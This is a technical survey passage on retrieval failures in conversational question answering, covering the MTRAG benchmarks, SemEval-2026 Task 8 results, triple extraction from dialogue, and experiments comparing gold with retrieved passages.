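Katsis and colleagues tested three search engines on the 777 MTRAG questions that had at least one marked passage. BM25 matches words and gives rare words more weight. BGE compares vectors that represent meaning. Elser uses a neural network to turn each text into a weighted list of words, which can include related words that aren't in the text.

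| Search engine | Query | Recall@5 | nDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Last message | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| BM25 | Rewritten message | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| BGE-base 1.5 | Last message | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| BGE-base 1.5 | Rewritten message | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Elser | Last message | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Elser | Rewritten message | 0.52 | 0.48 |

Even the best combination, Elser with rewriting, misses nearly half of the marked passages in its top five results. With ten results, its recall rises to 0.64. Recall@5 is 0.89 for the first question in a conversation but only 0.47 for later ones. On the harder follow-up benchmark, *MTRAG-UN*, the same combination again has the best recall@5, at 0.49.

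The MTRAG team then ran a competition, SemEval-2026 Task 8, with new questions about the same four document collections. Thirty-eight teams entered its retrieval track, Task A, which ranked them by nDCG, according to IBM's *MTRAGEval* page. Athanasiou, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) won with an nDCG@5 of 0.5776, reported in *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2026 Task 8*. The system in *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8* came second with 0.5475. Meng and Ilvovsky (2026), in *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, came third with 0.5453. The organizers' best baseline, which combined one rewritten query with Elser, scored 0.4795.

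The winning system uses a language model to rewrite each message in five ways, sends all five to Elser, and merges the results with a form of reciprocal rank fusion. In the basic version, a passage earns 1 ÷ (c + rank) points from each list that contains it, where c is a constant, so passages returned by several searches tend to score higher. With c = 10, a passage that comes second in two lists earns 0.17 points, while one that comes first in a single list earns 0.09. Athanasiou and colleagues found that varying the query in this way worked better than combining different search engines, although MTRAG's likely bias towards Elser may explain some of this advantage.

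Scores on different question sets aren't comparable. Meng and Ilvovsky's system scored 0.490 on the original MTRAG questions and, unchanged, 0.545 in the competition. The fairest measure of the winners' progress is therefore their lead over the baseline on the same questions, about 0.10. On MTRAG itself, *Retriever-Free Retrieval* (2026) reports an nDCG@5 of 0.650 for DecisionRAG, which uses a decision model to navigate the documents, and 0.464 for Elser with rewritten queries.

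Meng and Ilvovsky also measured how much each part of their system contributed by adding the parts one at a time and testing on the original MTRAG questions.

| Step | nDCG@5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Vector search on the last message | 0.346 | |
| Clean the collection and allow longer inputs | 0.351 | 0.005 |
| Use the organizers' rewritten messages | 0.394 | 0.043 |
| Use their own rewrites, by GPT-5.2 | 0.414 | 0.021 |
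| Search with the last message and the rewrite together | 0.415 | 0.001 |
| Add a second search engine, SPLADE-v3 | 0.467 | 0.052 |
| Add a reranker | 0.490 | 0.023 |

The largest gains came from rewriting and from the second engine, which works much like Elser and is good at matching names and exact terms.

### Messages that depend on earlier turns

In an example from Katsis and colleagues, a user learns that Tim Cook runs Apple and then types "its address?" The only useful word for a search engine is "address", which appears on pages about many companies, offices and websites. Rewriting the message as "What is the address of Apple Inc?" supplies the missing name.

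Rewriting questions to include the context they need from earlier turns improves retrieval. In *MTRAG-UN*, 46% of the questions in the retrieval test depend on earlier turns, and rewriting raised the Elser retriever's recall@5 on them from 0.39 to 0.52. Recall on questions that already stood alone rose less, from 0.40 to 0.46.

Unclear pronouns also explain very little of the drop after the first turn in MTRAG. With rewriting, recall@5 is 0.42 for later questions that depend on earlier turns and 0.48 for those that stand alone. If the dependent questions matched the standalone ones, recall for later turns would rise only from 0.47 to 0.48, still far below the 0.89 for first turns.

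The way the annotators worked may also explain some of the drop from 0.89 to 0.47. They started each conversation from a seed question, which either came from an existing question-answering dataset or was written from a chosen document, so the first question was likely to fit some document well. For later turns, the annotators were told to draw on different passages, and they could search using words from the answer. A passage found this way is often one that the ordinary search had missed. Real conversations may therefore show a smaller drop.

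The evidence on query reformulation is less consistent outside MTRAG. Alushi, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Comparison of RAG Methods Across Multi-Domain Conversational QA*, compared search methods on eight conversational datasets. In their setup, rewriting barely changed the search scores on any dataset. HyDE, which searches with an answer made up by a language model, roughly tripled the scores on the two hardest datasets. Meng and Ilvovsky, however, found that made-up documents and keyword lists consistently hurt retrieval because they distorted what the user meant. The results may differ because a made-up answer names the person or thing the user left out, which helps when the query is still vague but adds mostly guesswork when a good rewriter has already filled the gap.

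### Topic shifts

Suppose a user asks five questions about Barry Allen's comics and then asks, "How much do forensic scientists earn?" A search for the last question alone should work, because it makes sense without the earlier ones. A search for the whole conversation would probably return more pages about comics, because the embedder encodes all the text as one vector and most of the text is about comics.

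This is one reason sending the whole conversation to the search engine did worse on MTRAG than sending only the last message. Adding even a few turns of history also made retrieval worse. *Retriever-Free Retrieval* reports a similar result in a newer comparison. With the same embedder and reranker, nDCG@5 was 0.565 for the last turn alone and 0.509 for six turns.

Conversation history can help search when the topic stays the same. Alushi and colleagues found that search improved from turn to turn on CoQA, where each conversation is about a single text, and on SQA, where each is about a table. On TopiOCQA, which changes topic every three or four questions, and on INSCIT, search did badly from the start and got worse. They suggest measuring how similar a new message is to the conversation so far. A system could use this similarity to decide whether to include the history in the search.

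It is less clear whether long conversations are a problem in themselves. Meng and Ilvovsky report that their worst results cluster in later turns, especially after the fifth. *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, which uses questions from the same competition, shows no clear decline with depth. A cluster of failures could simply mean that many of the test questions come from late turns. (When users spread a single question over several turns, retrieval can suffer too, although *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* found that consolidating the conversation fully closes the gap for some search methods.)

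### Near matches in large collections

A customer asks about the monthly fee on a checking account. If the collection covers several banks, it probably contains a similar page for each. The bank's name may be the only clear difference between the pages, and the customer may have mentioned it four turns ago or not at all.

*MTRAG-UN* added collections of web pages from banks and telecommunications companies. Recall@5 was 0.32 for the banks and 0.39 for the telecoms, against an average of 0.52 for the four older collections. Similar pages from competing companies are a likely cause of the lower recall. The new collections also have longer documents and more links between pages, so an answer may depend on more than one page.

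Larger collections tend to have more near matches. The next table shows this for the eight datasets that Alushi and colleagues used, with ordinary vector search. It reports mean reciprocal rank, multiplied by 100. Each question scores 1 if the right passage comes first, 1/2 if second, and so on down to fifth place, and 0 otherwise, and these scores are then averaged.

| Dataset | Passages in the collection | Average passage length (tokens) | Mean reciprocal rank |
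|---|---|---|---|
| SQA | 185 | 454 | 66.1 |
| DoQA | 395 | 146 | 92.0 |
| CoQA | 499 | 329 | 72.5 |
| Doc2Dial | 1,238 | 350 | 49.0 |
| QReCC | 19,275 | 506 | 36.6 |
| QuAC | 26,315 | 511 | 35.3 |
| INSCIT | 29,497 | 101 | 8.0 |
| TopiOCQA | 169,231 | 97 | 8.7 |

Size can't be the whole explanation. INSCIT has only slightly more passages than QuAC, yet its score is less than a quarter of QuAC's. INSCIT and TopiOCQA also have much shorter passages than the other large collections, and their conversations were designed to move between topics. The table can't separate the effects of size, passage length and topic changes.

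A larger collection can be easier to search than a smaller one. On MTRAG, *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8* reports an nDCG@5 of 0.645 for Wikipedia, the largest of the four collections with 183,408 passages, but only 0.330 for finance, which has 61,022. The finance texts are short, informal forum posts about financial advice. Many posts probably discuss the same few problems in similar words, and an annotator may have marked only some of the useful ones.

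Fetching more candidates and reranking them helps with near matches only up to a point. Meng and Ilvovsky got their best results by reranking 100 candidates. With 500 to 1,000, the list contained so many near-duplicates and misleading passages that the final ranking could get worse.

Meng and Ilvovsky also examined the questions on which their system did worst, the fifth or so of competition questions with an nDCG@5 below 0.2. In 85.7% of these, no passage marked as relevant reached the final top ten, and they conclude that improving the initial search would help more than improving the reranker. This is plausible, but the figure doesn't prove it, because the reranker produces the final top ten. If the initial search found the right passage and the reranker left it in thirtieth place, that case would also count as a search failure.

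### Text cut into fixed chunks

Neighbouring passages in MTRAG overlap, so any stretch of up to 100 tokens is complete in at least one passage, but two sentences more than 512 tokens apart are never in the same one. If an account's name is at the top of a bank's page and its fee is listed 600 tokens further down, the passage with the fee may not include the name. A search for the account's name will then rank the passage without the fee higher.

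Splitting a relevant document into passages also leaves the retriever with many similar candidates to tell apart. In MTRAG, the average Wikipedia article became 42.7 passages, most of them about the same subject and with many of the same names.

A natural remedy is to split the text where the subject changes. Meng and Ilvovsky tried this, along with document-level chunks and a method that packs passages together, but none of these consistently beat the official passages. Some of the new chunks were too small to make sense, and others split the evidence. The benchmark also favours the official passages because annotators labelled those, so results for any other chunks must be mapped back to them before scoring. Different chunks could therefore help users without improving the benchmark score.

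### Several good passages for one message

If someone says they love Gouda, a well-informed partner could mention the Dutch city it is named after, how long it ages, or how it is made. When an annotator marks only one sentence as correct, every other good choice counts as an error.

Wizard of Wikipedia, with its single marked sentence per turn, has this problem. Dinan and colleagues compared several ways of predicting that sentence from the conversation alone:

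| Method | Topics seen in training | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Word overlap | 5.8% | 7.6% |
| Simple neural network (bag of words) | 23.0% | 8.9% |
| Best pretrained transformer | 25.5% | 23.7% |

Random choice succeeds about once in 40 attempts, so the model is choosing from a few dozen candidates that a search engine has already selected. Finding the marked sentence among all 93 million sentences in the database would be far harder.

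A model could make good choices and still score low on this test. If every message had four equally good sentences and the wizard picked one at random, a model that always chose one of the four would match the wizard only 25% of the time. Dinan and colleagues' model had an accuracy of 25.5%, which doesn't show whether its mismatched choices were good or poor. To find out, someone would have to judge whether each mismatched sentence would also have supported a good reply.

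In *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, Kochergin and Konovalov (2026) ran this kind of check on MTRAG with a language model, phi-4. For each question, they gave phi-4 the five passages a search engine had returned and had it judge whether those passages supported the core of the reference answer. They were interested in the cases where none of the five was a marked passage, which a benchmark would normally count as complete failures.

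The retrieved passages contained the answer in 23% of these apparent failures with the weakest search engine, and in 38% to 40% with the two strongest. With the best vector search, 37% of the 777 questions looked like complete failures. In 109 of these, or 14% of all questions, phi-4 classified the passages as supporting the answer, which leaves about 23% of questions as complete failures.

In 56 of the 109 cases, the answer was only in passages the annotators had never seen for that question. In another 29, the evidence included a passage they had marked for a different turn of the same conversation, and in 21 it included another chunk of a marked document. Only one case relied solely on passages the annotators had seen and rejected.

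A language model may accept too many passages when it acts as a judge. Phi-4 accepted 8% of the single passages that MTRAG's annotators had rejected, so some of the 109 are probably wrong, and no human has checked the passages that the annotators never saw. Kochergin and Konovalov's tests on another benchmark, RECOR, make it unlikely that most are wrong. In those tests, a small language model answered 62% to 67% of the questions correctly from passages that phi-4 had accepted, compared with 23% to 30% from passages phi-4 had judged insufficient. Without passages, the small model answered 1% correctly, mainly because it followed its instructions and declined to answer.

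Recall therefore measures how well an engine finds the marked passages, and probably understates how often the model receives what it needs. It understates this more for better engines, so the benchmark may also understate how much they have improved. Even a marked passage may not be enough on its own. When phi-4 judged marked passages one at a time, it found only 59% of them sufficient for the core of the answer, perhaps because many answers draw on several passages.

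### Extracting triples from conversation

Extraction turns text or speech into triples, often to build a database, while retrieval selects triples from an existing database when a user asks a question. A better search won't fix an extraction failure, because the fact is missing or wrong. In a retrieval failure, the right triple is in the database but the language model never receives it.

Vossen, Báez Santamaría and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Triples from Dialogues for Conversational Social Agents*, studied how to turn what people tell chatbots into triples, so that the chatbots can remember it. For example, "I have three white cats" from a user named Lenka becomes (Lenka, have, three-white-cats). They tested a hand-written grammar, two neural networks trained on conversations, the language model Llama 3.2, and two general-purpose tools.

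On 88 single statements, the grammar did best, getting 45 complete triples right (a precision of 51.14%). The better of the two trained networks reached 45.45% and Llama 12.50%. One of the general-purpose tools, built for Wikipedia text, got none right. The grammar's score is inflated because Vossen and colleagues had tuned it to these simple, artificial test sentences, and they describe the score as a ceiling. Llama's score is probably too low because they gave it a few examples but didn't refine the prompt. The study therefore provides little evidence of what current language models could do.

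Real exchanges are much harder, because the parts of a fact are often spread over several turns. In one example, a speaker is asked "Do you want to live in New York city?" and replies, "The city is too busy and loud." The annotators recorded the triple (speaker 1, like, living in New York) and marked it as negative. To extract it, a program must work out that "the city" is New York and that the complaint means no.

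In three-turn exchanges, the better trained network got only 3.29% of complete triples right. It found the correct subject in 68% of cases, the correct object in 26%, and the correct relation in 18%. If these errors were independent, all three parts would be right in 0.68 × 0.26 × 0.18 = 3.2% of cases, which is close to the actual result. When the exchange contained a pronoun or another reference to an earlier phrase, the network got 1 of 78 triples right. The scoring is strict, and even the human annotators didn't always agree on complete triples, but their average pairwise F1 of 0.77 was still far above the network's result.

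### Retrieving triples from a database

Even a database with perfect triples can be hard to search. A text search for the earlier question about Barry Allen, "Which issue was he first in?", will at least return something about first issues. A database lookup needs an exact entry to start from, so the system must work out that "he" refers to Barry Allen. It must also match "first in" to the relation "first appearance".

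If the user writes "the Flash" instead, the system has to choose between the entries for the two heroes and those for the comics, television series and film of the same name, a step called entity linking. If it picks Jay Garrick, the triples it retrieves may all be true but will be about the wrong man. A paragraph about Garrick would probably mention that he was the first of several Flashes, which could help the language model detect the mistake, but a bare triple such as (Jay Garrick, first appearance, Flash Comics #1) leaves that out.

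Some questions require a chain of triples. Answering "What else has the director of *Nights in Rodanthe* made?" takes two steps, or hops, first from the film to its director and then from the director to other films. If each entry has 20 triples, there are 20 candidates after one hop, 400 after two and 8,000 after three. Following only the relevant relations reduces these numbers, but the system has to identify them first. Errors also compound, so a system that chooses correctly 90% of the time at each hop will complete three hops correctly only about 73% of the time (0.9³ ≈ 0.73).

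In open-ended chat, many different sentences or triples could support a good reply. If someone says they enjoyed *Nights in Rodanthe*, the reply could mention either of its stars, the director or the novel it was based on.

Facts in a database can also be missing or out of date. A triple that names a company's chief executive becomes wrong when that person leaves and stays wrong until someone edits it. Unless the triple includes dates, it doesn't show how old it is. Missing facts are harder to interpret. If a search for a director's awards returns nothing, the director may never have won any, or nobody may have entered them. A chatbot that treats every empty result as a "no" will give some users false answers.

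## Experiments that replace perfect knowledge with retrieved knowledge

The most direct way to measure how much imperfect retrieval worsens a model's replies is to ask the model the same questions twice, once with the gold passages and once with whatever a search engine returns. The model and its instructions also stay the same, so a difference in the replies should come from the difference in knowledge.

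Replacing perfect knowledge with retrieved knowledge changes several things at once, because a search can miss the right passage, return distractors and change the amount of text. A lower score therefore shows that retrieval hurt performance, but not which of these changes was responsible. To separate the causes, researchers have to alter the passages deliberately.

The standard of faithfulness usually changes too, from the gold knowledge in the first run to the retrieved knowledge in the second.

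### Early comparisons in open-ended chat

In 2018, Dinan and colleagues tested their end-to-end model on Wizard of Wikipedia, first with the sentence the human wizard had chosen and then with a sentence the model chose itself from the search results. They scored replies by their word overlap with the wizard's. On topics seen in training, the model's F1 was 35.5 with the wizard's sentence and 16.9 with its own choice. On new topics, F1 fell from 32.2 to 14.4.

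These figures probably exaggerate the loss in quality. The wizard wrote each reply with the gold sentence in view, so a model given the same sentence can match many of the wizard's words by copying. A model that had to choose its own sentence may often have picked a different but equally suitable one and lost that overlap.

Shuster and colleagues compared retrieved knowledge with no knowledge. Their human raters found far fewer factual errors in replies from models that searched Wikipedia than in replies from a similar model that didn't, so imperfect retrieval can still be a large improvement. But in two of their designs, going from 5 documents to 25 lowered Knowledge F1, and the raters found more hallucination. Word overlap with human replies rose, so choosing the number of documents by that measure alone would have meant choosing the setting with more hallucination.

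A recent system by Athanasiou and colleagues shows something similar on a smaller scale, gaining 2.7 points out of 100 on MTRAG's questions when its answer-writing stage was given three retrieved passages instead of five.

### MTRAG's three settings

Katsis and colleagues added a setting between perfect and real retrieval. They tested nine language models from 2024 on the same questions with three kinds of knowledge:

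- **Gold only.** The model gets the passages that annotators marked as relevant. If the question is unanswerable, it gets no passages.
- **Gold plus retrieved.** The model gets the marked passages and enough search results to bring the total to five.
- **Retrieved only.** The model gets the top five search results, as in an ordinary RAG system.

The middle setting needs room for extra passages, so the comparison covers only the 426 questions with at most two gold passages.

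The table shows two of the scores. The judge score is the median rating from several language models that compare the reply with the human reference answer. The faithfulness score, introduced by Es and colleagues, measures how faithful the reply is to the supplied passages. Both scores apply MTRAG's rule that a reply to an unanswerable question earns marks only if it says "I don't know".

| | Judge: gold only | Judge: gold plus retrieved | Judge: retrieved only | Faithfulness: gold only | Faithfulness: gold plus retrieved | Faithfulness: retrieved only |
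|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference answers | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| *Average of all nine models* | *0.67* | *0.65* | *0.62* | *0.63* | *0.66* | *0.62* |

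The judge score generally falls as the knowledge gets worse. GPT-4o's score fell by 0.05 when extra passages were added and by another 0.02 when the gold passages were no longer guaranteed. For five of the nine models, including Qwen 2.5 72B, the second drop was larger. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether extra passages or missing gold passages do more damage.

Retrieval also accounts for only part of the gap between the models and the human answers. GPT-4o scored 0.21 below the human answers with the gold passages and another 0.07 lower with retrieved ones. Some of the 0.21 is an artefact, because the judges compared each human answer with itself. But raters in a separate human evaluation, which also used the gold passages, preferred the human answers too, which won 59.3% of their comparisons, against 47.8% for GPT-4o.

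Llama 3.1 70B is an exception. Its judge score rose from 0.62 to 0.64 when it received extra passages. Katsis and colleagues found that it responded "I don't know" too often when it had only the gold passages, and that more text made it more likely to answer. Its accuracy at deciding whether to answer rose from 0.78 to 0.83.

### Why the faithfulness score can rise as the knowledge gets worse

Adding search results to the gold passages raised the faithfulness score of eight models and left GPT-4o's unchanged. Qwen 2.5 72B's faithfulness score rose from 0.65 to 0.71, although its judge score fell from 0.71 to 0.69. Katsis and colleagues attribute the increases to copying from the additional passages, and warn that the higher scores don't mean the answers are more correct.

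An extra passage can raise the score in two ways. It may support something the model would have written anyway, or the model may use it to write something new that is supported but may not help the user.

The human answers give a rough estimate of the first effect, because their text is the same in every setting. Their faithfulness score rose by only 0.01 with the extra passages. The effect could be larger for a model, because its replies contain more unsupported statements that a new passage could support. Still, most of Qwen's gain of 0.06 probably came from changes in what it wrote. Fewer wrongful refusals could also raise the score, and may have done so for Llama 3.1 70B, but Qwen's accuracy at deciding whether to answer was 0.87 in all three settings.

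With only the retrieved passages as evidence, the faithfulness score of the human answers dropped from 0.87 to 0.67. The answers were unchanged, but the search had missed passages on which the annotators had based them. When the text is fixed, any change in its faithfulness score comes from the passages retrieved.

The human answers kept 77% of their score even though the same search finds only about half of the marked passages in its top five. Unmarked passages probably supported some of the statements. The unanswerable questions also raise the average, because an "I don't know" earns full marks whatever the search returns.

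GPT-4o's score of 0.65 in this setting is not directly comparable to the similar human score, because GPT-4o wrote its replies from the retrieved passages and people wrote theirs from different ones. When human raters scored answers to 152 questions for faithfulness to the gold passages, the human answers got 3.8 out of 4 and GPT-4o's got 3.5.

The follow-up benchmark, *MTRAG-UN*, repeats the comparison between gold and retrieved passages with 13 mostly newer models. The faithfulness of the human answers again fell the most, from 0.85 to 0.69, while that of the models fell by between 0.01 and 0.06. The strongest model, gpt-oss-120b, went from 0.65 to 0.59 on faithfulness and from 0.76 to 0.65 on the judge score. These numbers are harder to interpret because the models could receive up to ten gold passages but only five retrieved ones, and because gpt-oss-120b also served as a judge and may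 have given higher scores to answers in its own style.

### When the answer isn't in the documents

Retrieval can also fail because the collection doesn't contain the answer. Athanasiou and colleagues cite an MTRAG question about where the Cardinals play this week. The collection has a Cardinals schedule, but only for 2017. A search will return it, and a model that overlooks the year will give a confident wrong answer.

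MTRAG has 55 unanswerable questions, which come with no passages in the gold-only setting. The model is instructed to say that it has no specific information if the documents don't contain an answer, but GPT-4o declined only about one in five of these questions, for a score of 0.20.

Retrieved passages seem to make declining even rarer. The 55 questions have no gold passages, so all of them meet the selection rule for the 426 questions in the table. A program that always answered would therefore make the right decision on 371 of the 426, an accuracy of 0.87. With retrieved passages, the nine models scored between 0.74 and 0.87, so none did better than that program.

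An extra step that checks the evidence before answering helped only a little. In Athanasiou and colleagues' system, three GPT-4o judges assess the passages, the sentences extracted from them, and the draft answer, and a fourth step combines their verdicts. The system identified 12 of the 55 unanswerable questions but wrongly refused about 33 of the 777 that had at least a partial answer (calculated from the reported rates). A stricter version identified 15 but wrongly refused about 60. The judges that assessed the passages and sentences often correctly rejected weak evidence, while the judge that assessed the draft tended to accept anything plausible.

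Newer models may be better at this. *MTRAG-UN*, in which 28% of the questions have no answer or only a partial one, found that DeepSeek-V3 and the two gpt-oss models often responded that they could not answer. But that result comes from the gold setting, where an unanswerable question has no marked passages. It is easier to detect that documents are missing than to detect that five relevant-looking passages don't contain the answer.

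Models also did badly on underspecified questions, such as one about a fast-food chain that the user hasn't named. The right reply is to ask which chain the user means or to list the likely ones. Most models picked one interpretation and answered on that basis, even though their instructions were to ask for clarification.

Small changes to a prompt can have a large effect. Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues (2026), in *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, had a language model revise its own prompt for answering from supplied passages. The revised prompt encouraged the model to give the most helpful answer possible and share partial information. The overall score on 96 test questions fell from 0.757 to 0.648, mainly because the system stopped declining questions it couldn't answer.

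Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sufficient Context*, studied the same problem with standalone questions instead of conversations. They used a language model to sort cases by whether the supplied text contained enough information for a definite answer, then looked at the errors in each group. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 did well when the text was sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it wasn't. Smaller models often made errors or abstained even when the text was sufficient.

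Models can give more wrong answers with insufficient text than with no text. Gemma, one of the smaller models, answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly without any text and 66.1% incorrectly with insufficient text. The two groups of questions may differ in difficulty, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the presence of relevant-looking text made the model more likely to answer.

### The two answer tracks of SemEval-2026

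The SemEval-2026 competition also had two tracks for written answers. Systems received the gold passages in Task B and had to search for passages themselves in Task C. According to IBM's task page, both tracks ranked systems by the harmonic mean of three scores: faithfulness, the judge score and a measure of overlap with the reference answer and the passages. A harmonic mean is pulled toward the lowest score, so two good scores can't make up for a very poor one.

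The top score was 0.783 in Task B and 0.586 in Task C. Imperfect retrieval may not account for all of this 0.197 difference, because different teams won the two tracks and Task B contained a shortcut.

Bondarenko and colleagues, who won Task B, report that 97 of the 507 test questions were unanswerable and that all of these came with an empty set of passages. This allowed a shortcut: a system could get full marks on nearly a fifth of the test by checking whether it had received any text. Their system did this, replacing its output with a fixed refusal whenever the passages were missing. In Task C, as in a real product, the search returns something for every question, so the system has to use the passages' content to determine whether they help.

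Two teams' results in both tracks suggest how much the shortcut matters:

| | Task B (gold passages) | Task C (retrieved passages) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| System that refused when passages were missing | 0.770 | 0.541 | −0.229 |
| System with no check for unanswerable questions | 0.512 | 0.487 | −0.026 |

Athanasiou and colleagues, who built the first system, mention compounding retrieval errors as a cause of the drop but conclude that the main problem was deciding when to answer. A rough calculation supports this. If the system earned full marks on the 97 questions in Task B and, in Task C, caught the same 22% of unanswerable questions as in development, each of its three scores would drop by at least 0.191 × 0.78 ≈ 0.15. Its overlap score fell by 0.23, from 0.633 to 0.400, so the unanswerable questions alone could account for almost two-thirds of that drop.

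The second system, described in *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, didn't get the easy marks in Task B, so it had less to lose when using retrieved passages. Its judge and overlap scores were somewhat higher with the gold passages, as expected, but its faithfulness score was higher with retrieved passages (0.663 against 0.598). The team suggests this is because GPT-4.1 both ranked the passages and wrote the answers, so it received text it was likely to use. Having more text to draw on may also have helped, as with Qwen.

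Without the special scoring of refusals, the same system's faithfulness score rose much further, from 0.590 with gold passages to 0.804 with retrieved ones. The empty passages probably explain much of this rise. A response written without any passages has nothing to support it, whereas a response based on irrelevant search results can be fully supported by them and still not answer the user's question.

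### How retrieval limits the whole system

A simple formula shows why results with gold knowledge can't predict how well a complete system will do:

overall success = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Let *r* be the chance that the search finds the evidence needed for a question, *a* be the chance of a good reply when it does, and *b* be the chance of a good reply when it doesn't. A study that always supplies the gold knowledge measures only *a*.

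To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the search finds the needed evidence for 60% of questions, and the model replies well to 90% of those and 20% of the rest. The overall success rate is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

| Change | r | a | b | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Perfect use of the evidence when it is there | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
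| Better search | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 |
| More honest refusals when it is missing | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.78 |

In this example, making replies more faithful to gold knowledge could add at most 0.06. Better retrieval adds more, and so does training the model to decline to answer when it has no evidence, provided that a refusal counts as a good reply. If only correct answers count, refusals add nothing, and b depends on what the model learned in training.

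A benchmark's average recall is a different quantity from r. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions with two marked passages each. A search engine that finds one of the two passages for every question has an average recall of 0.5, and so does one that finds both for 50 questions and neither for the other 50. If an answer needs both passages, r is 0 for the first engine and 0.5 for the second. If either passage is enough, r is 1 for the first and still 0.5 for the second.

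Real scores are uneven in this way. The retrieval system of Meng and Ilvovsky had an average nDCG@5 of 0.545 in the competition, but it scored zero on 16.8% of the questions and above 0.5 on 61.1%. It found at least one marked passage for the other 83.2%, but we can't tell from the average for how many of these it found enough to answer. Unmarked passages that contain the answer also raise r without raising the measured recall.

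The values of a and b can also vary for the same model. When retrieval finds the needed passage, it usually returns four others with it, so the gold-plus-retrieved setting gives a better estimate of a than the gold-only setting. Questions that are easy to search for may also be easier to answer. In MTRAG, retrieval is far better for the first question in a conversation than for later ones, and nearly all the models also answered first questions better than later ones when given the gold passages. Multiplying an average r by an average a does not account for this link.

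### Whether good retrieval predicts good answers

In the competition, the teams with the best retrieval didn't produce the best answers. The top three teams in the retrieval track came 11th, 20th and 15th out of 29 in Task C. *5ting at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that came third in Task C with a retrieval score of only 0.472, slightly below the organisers' best baseline. But the teams also used different models, prompts and rules for refusing, any of which could outweigh a difference in retrieval.

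Comparing questions within one system removes those differences. For *uva-irlab-conv*, questions with better retrieval tended to get better answers, with correlations of 0.48 for the overlap score and 0.41 for the judge score, but the correlation with faithfulness was only 0.08. Better retrieval helped the system give the right information, but a reply based on the wrong passage could be just as faithful to that passage.

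*Beyond Relevance* (Samuel, Martin and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test, and it covers systems that write reports from many documents. Assessors had broken a complete answer to each question into small pieces of information, called nuggets. The study examined whether search results that cover more nuggets lead to reports that cover more of them. It tested 15 combinations of search engine and reranker with four ways of producing a report, on two text benchmarks, and included a smaller test with video.

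The correlations were strong, both for individual questions and for the average performance of whole search systems. They were strongest when the search and the report had the same goal. A search measure that rewards new information better predicts the quality of a broad report than one that gives credit for five passages repeating the same fact. The correlation was weaker for systems that search repeatedly, since these can send another query to fill gaps in the first results.

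Samuel and colleagues conclude that developers can use retrieval scores as an early, easy-to-compute indicator of how much information a report will cover. They leave out faithfulness because, they argue, it depends on the language model. The MTRAG results give some reason to doubt this, because the same models' faithfulness scores changed when only the passages changed. A report can also cover every nugget and still contain invented claims, which a coverage measure wouldn't detect.

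## Experiments that add irrelevant, misleading or contradictory knowledge

To learn which kinds of bad passage make responses worse, researchers run controlled experiments. They start with enough knowledge to answer the question, then choose what noise to add or what to alter. MTRAG's gold-plus-retrieved setting is similar, but its extra passages were whatever the search engine returned.

Suppose the system has the gold sentence, which dates Barry Allen's first appearance to October 1956. An experimenter could add:

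- a random passage, such as a page about bridges
- a distractor on the same topic, such as a true account of Jay Garrick's debut
- a false statement, such as the fan page that gives the month as November.

The fan page also makes the supplied passages contradict each other. To make the text conflict only with what the model learned in training, the experimenter can instead replace the gold sentence with a false one.

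### Damaged facts and wording in dialogue

Wang, Qu and colleagues (2024) ran one of the few such experiments on dialogue in *Improving the Robustness of Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue via Contrastive Learning*. They used Chinese conversations about films, grounded in triples, and damaged the test data in eight ways. Six changed the conversation and two changed the triples.

They compared two versions of the small model BART. Both read the triples in the same way, but only one, EnCo, was also trained to resist noise. The BLEU-1 scores measure how many of a reply's words also occur in the human reply.

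| Change to the test data | BART with triples | EnCo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 | 40.1 |
| Delete 30% of the words in the conversation | 34.1 | 36.0 |
| Replace 30% of the words with random ones | 32.4 | 34.5 |
| Replace 30% of the nouns with synonyms | 33.5 | 35.5 |
| Delete 30% of the earlier messages | 34.0 | 35.1 |
| Paraphrase the conversation | 33.3 | 35.3 |
| Have ChatGPT add typos, abbreviations and similar noise | 31.6 | 34.1 |
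| Delete 30% of the entities in the triples | 32.9 | 37.4 |
| Replace 30% of the entities in the triples | 31.8 | 36.1 |

The extra training uses altered copies of each example. "Positive" copies paraphrase the conversation without changing its names and drop up to 15% of the triples. "Negative" copies delete or swap some of the names, making the same change in the conversation and the triples. The model learns to write the human reply for the original and for the positive copies. A contrastive loss also trains it to encode the original conversation, c, more like a positive copy, c⁺, than like a negative one, c⁻:

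loss = −log [ f(c, c⁺) ÷ (f(c, c⁺) + f(c, c⁻)) ], where f(a, b) = exp(a · b).

This training roughly halved the average drop caused by bad triples, from 6.6 points to 3.3. It helped much less with altered conversations, where the average drop went from 5.8 points to 5.0. It isn't clear which part of the training produced these improvements. Removing either part lowered performance by about 3 to 4 points, but Wang and colleagues ran that test on clean data. The contrastive loss also compares only the encoded conversations, so it doesn't directly train the model to distinguish true triples from false ones.

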